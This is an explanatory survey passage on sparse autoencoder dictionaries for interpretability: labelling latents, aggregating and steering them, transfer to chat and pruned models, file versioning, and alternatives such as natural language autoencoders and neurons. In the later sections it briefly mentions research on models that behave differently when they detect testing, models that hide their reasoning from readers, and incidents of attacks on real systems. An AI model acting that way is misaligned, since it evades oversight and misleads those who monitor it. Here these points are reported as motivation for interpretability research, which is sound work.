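Users who want to study a latent for medical questions still have to find one. On Neuronpedia they can search existing labels or enter a text and see which latents fire. They can sort the text search results by how often a latent fires in the text, by its highest activation or by its density, the share of ordinary tokens on which it fires. They can also hide the start-of-text token and change a density threshold, which was set to 0.75% on the search page for one Llama Scope dictionary. Two groups that enter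 the same question with different settings may start with different latents.

A latent's label depends on the model that writes it and on the texts that model is given. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues give a language model passages where a latent fires and passages where it doesn't, and ask it to explain the difference. They then score the explanation with a detection test.

Suppose a latent fires strongly on drug doses and weakly on the amounts in recipes. A language model given only the strongest examples might label it "drug doses", while one given examples from the whole range might label it "amounts of a substance". If the contrasting passages used to test these labels are all about sport or politics, both labels will look accurate. A contrasting passage about a drug's price would test whether the latent responds to the dose or just to the drug. A group relying on the "drug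 doses" label would take the latent as evidence that the model under study recognises medical questions, while a group with the broader label would keep looking for such evidence.

Relabelling a latent can change what it seems useful for. Jørgensen and Hansen's replacement labels from Stack Exchange tags improved steering without changing the dictionary. The labelling tools also change. Safety's copy of the SAELens history includes improvements to Neuronpedia's automatic labelling and an update to a newly released version of an interpretability package. Labels made before and after such changes may differ even if the examples are the same.

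Labels can also be published later than the dictionaries. Neuronpedia announced on the demo page for Gemma Scope 2, the suite by McDougall and colleagues, that the files were complete but that it was still producing labels and expected to finish by 26 January 2026. Groups that began work in the meantime could have had the same dictionaries but different sets of labels to search. A latent keeps its number when somebody rewrites its label, so a paper that quotes a label should also give the number and the date.

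### From activations to a finding

A latent has a separate activation on every token, but the groups want one answer for each question. Suppose the medical latent has activations of 0, 0, 3.1, 0.4 and 0 on a five-token question. The table shows how the answer depends on the rule for combining these activations.

| Rule | Result | Is the latent present? |
|---|---|---|
| Any activation above 0 | Two active tokens | Yes |
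| Highest activation above 1 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Sum above 1 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Softmax-weighted average above 1 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Mean above 1 | 0.7 | No |
| Last token above 1 | 0 | No |

The softmax-weighted average gives each token a weight proportional to the exponential of its activation, so the largest activation counts most. Group A accepts any activation and concludes that the model registers a medical question, while Group B requires a mean above 1 and concludes that it doesn't.

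Published studies use all of these approaches. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares the mean, the maximum, the last token and a softmax-weighted sum. *SAE-FiRE* (2025), which uses Gemma Scope to predict surprises in company earnings, sums each latent's activations over a conference-call transcript of up to 20,000 tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also sums them, but records only whether the total is above zero. Classifiers using these on-off values beat those using the model's ordinary activations, although keeping only the strongest latents on each token did better in some settings.

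Studies that directly compare rules for combining a latent's activations across tokens have favored different ones. In *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses latents to search documents, sums did slightly but consistently better than maximums. The suggested reason is that a sum keeps the evidence from repeated activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) found the mean slightly better than the maximum on classification tasks with texts cut to 128 tokens. These results are compatible because the sum is the mean multiplied by the number of tokens, so the two rank texts of the same length in the same order.

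The rules differ much more when text lengths vary. Adding five tokens on which the latent is inactive to the example halves the mean to 0.35 but leaves the sum and the maximum unchanged. The "any activation" rule is easier to satisfy in longer texts. If a latent fires by accident on one token in 1,000, independently each time, it will fire in about 10% of 100-token texts, 63% of 1,000-token texts, and almost all 20,000-token transcripts.

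The choice of aggregation rule can also affect comparisons between methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes using latents from the last token beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the datasets in one test. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to the 19.6% mentioned earlier. They also found that taking the maximum of each ordinary activation works poorly, as one might expect if single coordinates have no particular meaning. A rule that suits latents can therefore be a bad choice for ordinary probes.

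### How strongly to change a latent

The groups test whether the latent affects the model's answers by changing its activation. They can multiply the activation, set it to a fixed value or add the latent's direction to the residual stream. In the five-token example, multiplying by 4 raises 3.1 to 12.4 and 0.4 to 1.6 and leaves the three zeros unchanged. Setting the activation to 12.4 on every token also activates the latent on the three tokens where it was zero. Both groups could describe either intervention as "amplifying the latent".

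Users have to decide how strongly to amplify a latent, because Gemma Scope doesn't recommend a strength for any of them. In Che and Li's tests of the unknown-name latent, a high but natural value had almost no measurable effect, while an extreme value had a measurable one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 makes the problem worse, because amplifying a mixed latent pushes the model towards several concepts at once, possibly in a combination that never occurs in ordinary text.

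The strength also affects which other latents seem to respond. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) changed one latent at a time in one layer of a small Pythia model and recorded which latents were active in the next. The experiments used five pairs of public TopK dictionaries, mostly from EleutherAI, and covered every active latent at 512 places in the test text.

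| Change to the latent's activation | Cases where the set of active latents in the next layer changed |
|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.9 | 19–25% |
| Multiply by 0 | 74–89% |
| Multiply by 4 | 95–99% |

Small changes can have large effects because TopK has a sharp cutoff. Suppose a dictionary keeps the two highest pre-activations, and three latents have 5.00, 3.02 and 3.00. If an intervention lowers the second by 0.03, to 2.99, its activation falls from 3.02 to 0 and the third latent's activation rises from 0 to 3.00. When zeroing a latent changed the active set, the latents that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations.

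An attribution graph, a map of how latents in different layers influence each other, usually misses these jumps because it predicts the effect of an intervention from the slopes at the starting point and assumes that the same latents stay active. Li measured the error of these predictions relative to the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. When Li set one latent to zero in layer 3 of Pythia 70M, the usual graph had a median error of 0.739 in layer 4. Li's version, which adds the predicted changes to all pre-activations and applies TopK again, reduced this to 0.121.

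However, better predictions of the latents did not lead to better predictions of the model's behaviour. Li put the predicted activations back into the model and tried to predict how its preference for the correct verb form would change. The average error was 0.285 with the new graph, higher than the 0.146 with the usual graph and the 0.237 from predicting no change. The test held fixed the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Li explains that this part changes in the model's actual response, and that the change largely cancels the excess from latents switching on and off.

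A group that wants to know the effect of a few interventions can just run the model again. On an Nvidia A100 chip, 48 exact interventions took 2.93 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for Li's graph. The group still has to choose how strongly to intervene, because zeroing a latent and multiplying it by 4 can give different lists of affected latents.

Li studied models with at most 160 million parameters, and the percentages may differ for Gemma. They also depend on the activation rule. In a pair of ReLU dictionaries, where activations rise smoothly from zero, latents switching on or off accounted for only 5% of the change. Li did not measure a pair that uses JumpReLU, Gemma Scope's activation rule, which falls somewhere in between. JumpReLU does not fix the number of active latents, but each latent still jumps from zero to its threshold when it switches on.

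Finally, groups must decide how to handle reconstruction error. If they replace an activation with an edited reconstruction, they measure the combined effect of the edit and the imperfect reconstruction. For a dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia lists the model's prediction error as 2.94 normally and 3.05 with the reconstruction. Suppose the error rises to 3.07 when a group also sets a latent to zero. The total increase over the original model is 0.13, but removing the latent added only 0.02. SAELens can add the missing part of the activation back, so that the model is unchanged when no latents are edited. Users have to switch this option on, and one example in the SAELens guide edits latents without it.

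### Defaults and standards

Defaults settle several of these choices for most users. Google built the scaling and the decoder bias into the released weights, so users don't have to choose a scaling factor. SAELens's "canonical" names select an L0, its examples suggest a width, and Neuronpedia displays a label. Other choices have no obvious default. Gemma Scope does not specify how to combine activations over a text or how strong to make an intervention, and the libraries' examples differ on whether to count the first token.

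A default saves time and makes two groups more likely to use the same settings, but nobody has to follow it. One group can use the canonical dictionary and another can use one with an L0 of 200, and neither has to explain its choice. By contrast, a laboratory working to a written standard would normally have to follow the stated procedure or record and justify any departure.

Defaults can also change without much notice. The change history describes the addition of the canonical dictionaries only as "add canonical saes", with no reason for choosing an L0 near 100. If the library's maintainers later linked one of the canonical names to another file, the same line of code would load different latents. The maintainers would have no duty to tell researchers who had published earlier papers, and a reader who repeated the analysis might blame the original researchers for the difference.

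A default may also be a poor choice. SAELens warns against TransformerLens's standard loader, which remains standard because it serves other purposes. If both groups used it, their results might agree closely even though both had fed the dictionary the wrong activations.

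## How far does a suite reach, and how long does it last?

Google DeepMind trained most of Gemma Scope on base models, but many people want to study other models, such as chat models, compressed copies that run on a laptop, or closed models like Claude. They also need the dictionaries to stay available and unchanged long enough for others to check their results.

### From base models to chat models

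Chat training changes a model's weights, so a dictionary trained on the base model may no longer fit. To test this, Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B respond to 1,024 prompts from Google's fine-tuning data for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from base dictionaries and from chat dictionaries. The base dictionaries did almost as well as the chat ones on prediction error but were further behind on fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

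Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses concepts it already had, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. Suppose the chat model's activations have a variance of 10, with 9 coming from old concepts and 1 from a new concept, such as whether the user sounds annoyed. A dictionary trained on the chat model that misses a tenth of each part has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.10. A dictionary trained on the base model that misses a tenth of the old part and all of the new part has a squared error of 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, for an FVU of 0.19. Using the base dictionary's reconstruction may barely hurt the model's predictions, but a researcher studying how the model handles annoyed users would still need the chat dictionary.

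Prediction error is a poor guide to how well a dictionary handles users' prompts. Replacing the chat model's activations on those prompts with reconstructions from a dictionary trained on the base model sometimes improved the chat model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues explain that chat training rewards good replies, so it does not specifically encourage accurate predictions of what users will write.

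The base dictionaries also had a fairly easy standard to match, because the chat dictionaries they were compared with had not been trained on conversations. Gemma Scope 2's chat dictionaries were, so they would be harder to match.

*Llama Scope* describes a similar test on 4,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. Reconstructions from the wider layer 15 dictionary raised the base model's prediction error by 0.162 and the chat model's by 0.090. The OpenMOSS team doesn't conclude that the dictionary suits the chat model better, because predictions in conversations may be harder to disturb. Only the dictionaries for the last layer transferred badly. The team had no chat-trained dictionaries for comparison.

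The interpretability company Goodfire trained dictionaries for Llama 3 8B in 2024. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, it reports that dictionaries trained on a base model or on web text had interesting latents but worked less well in chat applications, though it gives no figures. It conjectures that many of the latents that influence a chat model's behaviour fire on chat markers, for example to indicate the style of the coming reply.

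These findings are compatible because markers make up a small share of the tokens in a conversation, so a dictionary can handle them badly and still have a good average score. Even Gemma Scope's chat dictionaries were not trained on the markers that open the user's turn, so they may miss some of the latents that Goodfire found useful.

### Longer texts and other languages

The Llama Scope dictionaries were trained on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, but people often give chat models much longer documents. The OpenMOSS team tested two of the layer 15 dictionaries on 166 documents, each cut to 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the average reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. The error had stopped growing by then, so length seems to do little harm, at least to reconstruction.

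Gemma Scope may work less well in languages other than English. It did worst on the multilingual Europarl dataset, and its "living room" latent did not activate on the French phrase. Anyone using a Gemma Scope latent to study how Gemma refuses requests in Finnish should therefore test it on Finnish text first.

### Pruned models

Developers often shrink a model by pruning it, which means setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers the size of the activations each weight multiplies. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied published dictionaries from both Gemma Scope suites to pruned models.

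The table shows the results. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 64 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | FVU | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 410 | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| | 30%, Wanda | 489 | 0.283 | 93.1 |
| | 30%, magnitude | 2,359 | 0.369 | 52.9 |
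| | 50%, Wanda | 904 | 0.373 | 111.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 64.2 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| | 30%, Wanda | 822 | 0.016 | 10.4 |
| | 30%, magnitude | 333 | 0.024 | 10.0 |
| | 50%, Wanda | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable on models from which Wanda has removed up to half of the weights. For Gemma 2 2B with 30% removed, the figures support this, since perplexity and FVU both changed little. (They think the unpruned model's high perplexity probably comes from a mismatch in text length.)

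The Gemma 3 results are less reassuring. With half its weights pruned, the model can hardly predict text, yet the dictionary still has an FVU of only 0.024. With 30% pruned, Wanda gave a better FVU than magnitude pruning but a much worse perplexity. A low FVU therefore doesn't mean the latents still play their old roles, or even that the model still works. The unpruned model's FVU is also surprisingly good, at 0.011 with only 11 active latents. A few very large activations may dominate the score, as they can in Llama and Qwen models.

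Borobia and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on the original and pruned models and matched their latents. For Gemma 2 2B with 30% of weights removed by Wanda, 79% of latents had a close match in the original model's dictionary. Dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds shared less than 4% of their latents. They take this gap as evidence that the matching measures real effects of pruning.

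However, the comparisons between original and pruned models used seed 0 as their reference, so the dictionaries probably started from the same weights. They were also trained on only 1.5 million tokens, so much of their agreement may come from the shared starting point. This could also affect the study's finding that rare latents survive pruning better than common ones. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. A latent that rarely fires gets fewer updates in training, so it may have stayed closer to its starting direction.

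### What an open model can show about a closed one

The most capable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no public suites. The companies have trained dictionaries for some of their closed models, and a comparison in *Llama Scope* includes one with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. But outsiders cannot run a closed model's activations through a dictionary, because they normally see only the model's text output.

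A latent from Gemma can't be moved to Claude. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent's direction is a list of 2,304 numbers that has meaning only in that model's coordinates. Another model's activation vectors may have a different length, and even if the length is the same, a separately trained model would use its coordinates differently.

A hypothesis based on open models can still apply to a closed one. Ferrando and colleagues found latents for known and unknown names in three open models, so a closed model could plausibly have something similar, although the strength of its effects would be hard to predict. Outsiders could test part of the hypothesis by asking a closed model about "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Joordan". If it declined to answer only the second question, that would fit the hypothesis, but the model might be using a different mechanism.

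Drawing conclusions from the absence of a latent is harder. A small open model may lack a concept that a much more capable model has, and even models from the same developer can differ in important ways. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A study of this kind of reasoning in Gemma 2 2B could easily miss whatever makes that possible.

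The same uncertainty affects methods that don't use dictionaries. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the companies knows whether recent work on neurons applies to models with unpublished designs, but thinks it reasonable to expect at least some of it to transfer.

### Files that change and services that close

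Unlike a reference material in a jar, a file of weights doesn't decay, but its owner can replace or remove it.

EleutherAI's card for *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, a set of dictionaries for the residual stream of Llama 3 8B, describes only the layer 24 dictionary as finished. The others are early versions from an ongoing training run, and EleutherAI planned to update them as it progressed. The last upload came after 7,000 training steps. The card's sample command specifies the repository and layer but no version, so two people who used it for an unfinished layer a few weeks apart could load different weights.

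Such a change would be easy to miss. Further training normally leaves the numbering alone, so latent 500 would keep its number though its direction might have moved. Reconstruction scores might not show the change either, since Ghosh and colleagues found that they can stay almost the same when most latents no longer match closely. A reader who tried to repeat a finding about latent 500 might get a different result without knowing why.

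Researchers can prevent this by recording the revision they used. Hugging Face, which hosts the files, keeps a history of every repository and gives each saved state an identifier that anyone can use to download the files as they were at that point. A cryptographic hash similarly identifies the contents of a single file. It is a short string calculated from those contents, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change it.

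A revision or hash identifies the exact version of only the files it covers, not the language model, the loading library, the labels on Neuronpedia or the user's own choices. A hash also doesn't improve a dictionary, and it can permanently identify an unfinished one. If the owner deletes the file, a hash can't restore it, but users can check a private copy against the hash to confirm that it matches the original.

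Online services give users even less control. In September 2024, Goodfire released a website where people could chat with Llama 3 8B and change its latents. By February 2026, it had added a notice to its announcement saying that the demo interface and API were deprecated. Goodfire didn't mention the weights in the notice, and the original announcement had offered no files to download. Someone who had noted down an interesting latent on the site could no longer look it up there.

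The site had never shown the whole dictionary either, because Goodfire had filtered out many harmful latents and asked safety researchers who needed them to get in touch. A researcher who searched the site for a harmful concept and found nothing could not tell whether the dictionary lacked it or Goodfire had filtered it out.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

A suite is useful as a shared reference only while people keep working with it, even if every file stays online. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which made the largest suites, published negative results from a test of probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Probes that used SAE latents did worse than ordinary ones on prompts unlike the training examples, and fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

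*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from 1 December 2025 by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, describes their team's broader move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific problems and measuring progress on practical tasks. Five of the eight had worked on the first Gemma Scope. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives an example from research on models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In Nanda's view, attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless there, but subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on another worked.

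Less than three weeks after the post, the team released Gemma Scope 2, its most comprehensive suite, and still hoped the community would find the dictionaries useful. ARENA, an AI safety training programme, planned to replace the first suite with the second in its teaching materials. So people can keep using a suite after its makers have moved on to other research, but they may have to find and fix its problems themselves.

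### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) presents a possible alternative to SAEs. It says that SAEs have taught researchers a great deal, but that such tools "don't speak for themselves". A user gets a list of numbered latents and still has to work out what each one means.

A natural language autoencoder gives a written description instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average of

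‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer has to include useful information in its description, because the reconstructor has nothing else to work with.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it hasn't been trained on inputs with an activation in place of a word. The team therefore starts by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, after which they explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Further training raises this to 60% to 80% (an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4).

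The descriptions helped Anthropic investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, they suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led the team to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that SAEs can describe an activation only as a combination of latents from a fixed list, which can have unpredictable gaps. A verbalizer can produce text about anything, but that text can include false details, such as a king who isn't mentioned in the passage about a historical dynasty that it is describing. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens.

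The team released trained verbalizers for popular open models, and Neuronpedia hosts a page for trying them. But they are less convenient than a dictionary as a shared reference. Each latent in a dictionary has a number that other groups can look up, and it gives the same activation whenever the input is the same. A verbalizer chooses its words partly at random, so it can describe the same activation differently each time, and its descriptions have no numbered parts to look up. It also takes much more compute to run, because it generates several paragraphs with a full-sized language model for each activation.

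Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its goals. Lindsey says the team used to aim to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models think at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Another is that recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, have increased the need to find out why a model misbehaved.

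A team can give up on fully breaking down a model and still use SAEs. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool" and includes a project on a new variety. But SAEs face growing competition. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which applies one matrix per layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. They released the code and ready-made lenses, so many groups can share these files too.

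### Going back to neurons

Goodfire's researchers now argue that SAEs may have been an unnecessary detour. Cammarata believes the field misread its early evidence for superposition (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, about 90% of these sides had one main role, another 7% had two related roles, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

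According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs acquired them step by step from an original job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations a researcher includes.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested similar ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and described them. Given a description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

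The 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text, which can make an overly broad description look accurate, as it can for latents. Writing new text that activates a neuron is stronger evidence, because a vague description would help little with this. Even so, Tigges and colleagues found that their descriptions worked best for strong activations, which fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that neurons are harder to interpret over their full range of activations.

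Neurons are easier than latents for different groups to discuss in common, because they are part of the model and don't depend on a second training run with its own seed, width and L0. The model's exact version, a layer and a number are enough to identify one. But many published dictionaries are trained on the residual stream, which has no neurons. People also need to describe what each neuron does, and they can disagree about that just as they do about latents.

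The Qwen team released Qwen-Scope well after Google DeepMind had made SAE research a lower priority, and presented it mainly as a practical tool for developing models. A dictionary could help with that even if many of its latents would not reappear in another training run. For a developer, the important comparison is with methods that need less compute, such as those that did better than SAEs at steering in AxBench.

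In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models, alongside its existing pages for latents. Groups that disagree about which components to study can therefore still use the same website, and often the same open models.
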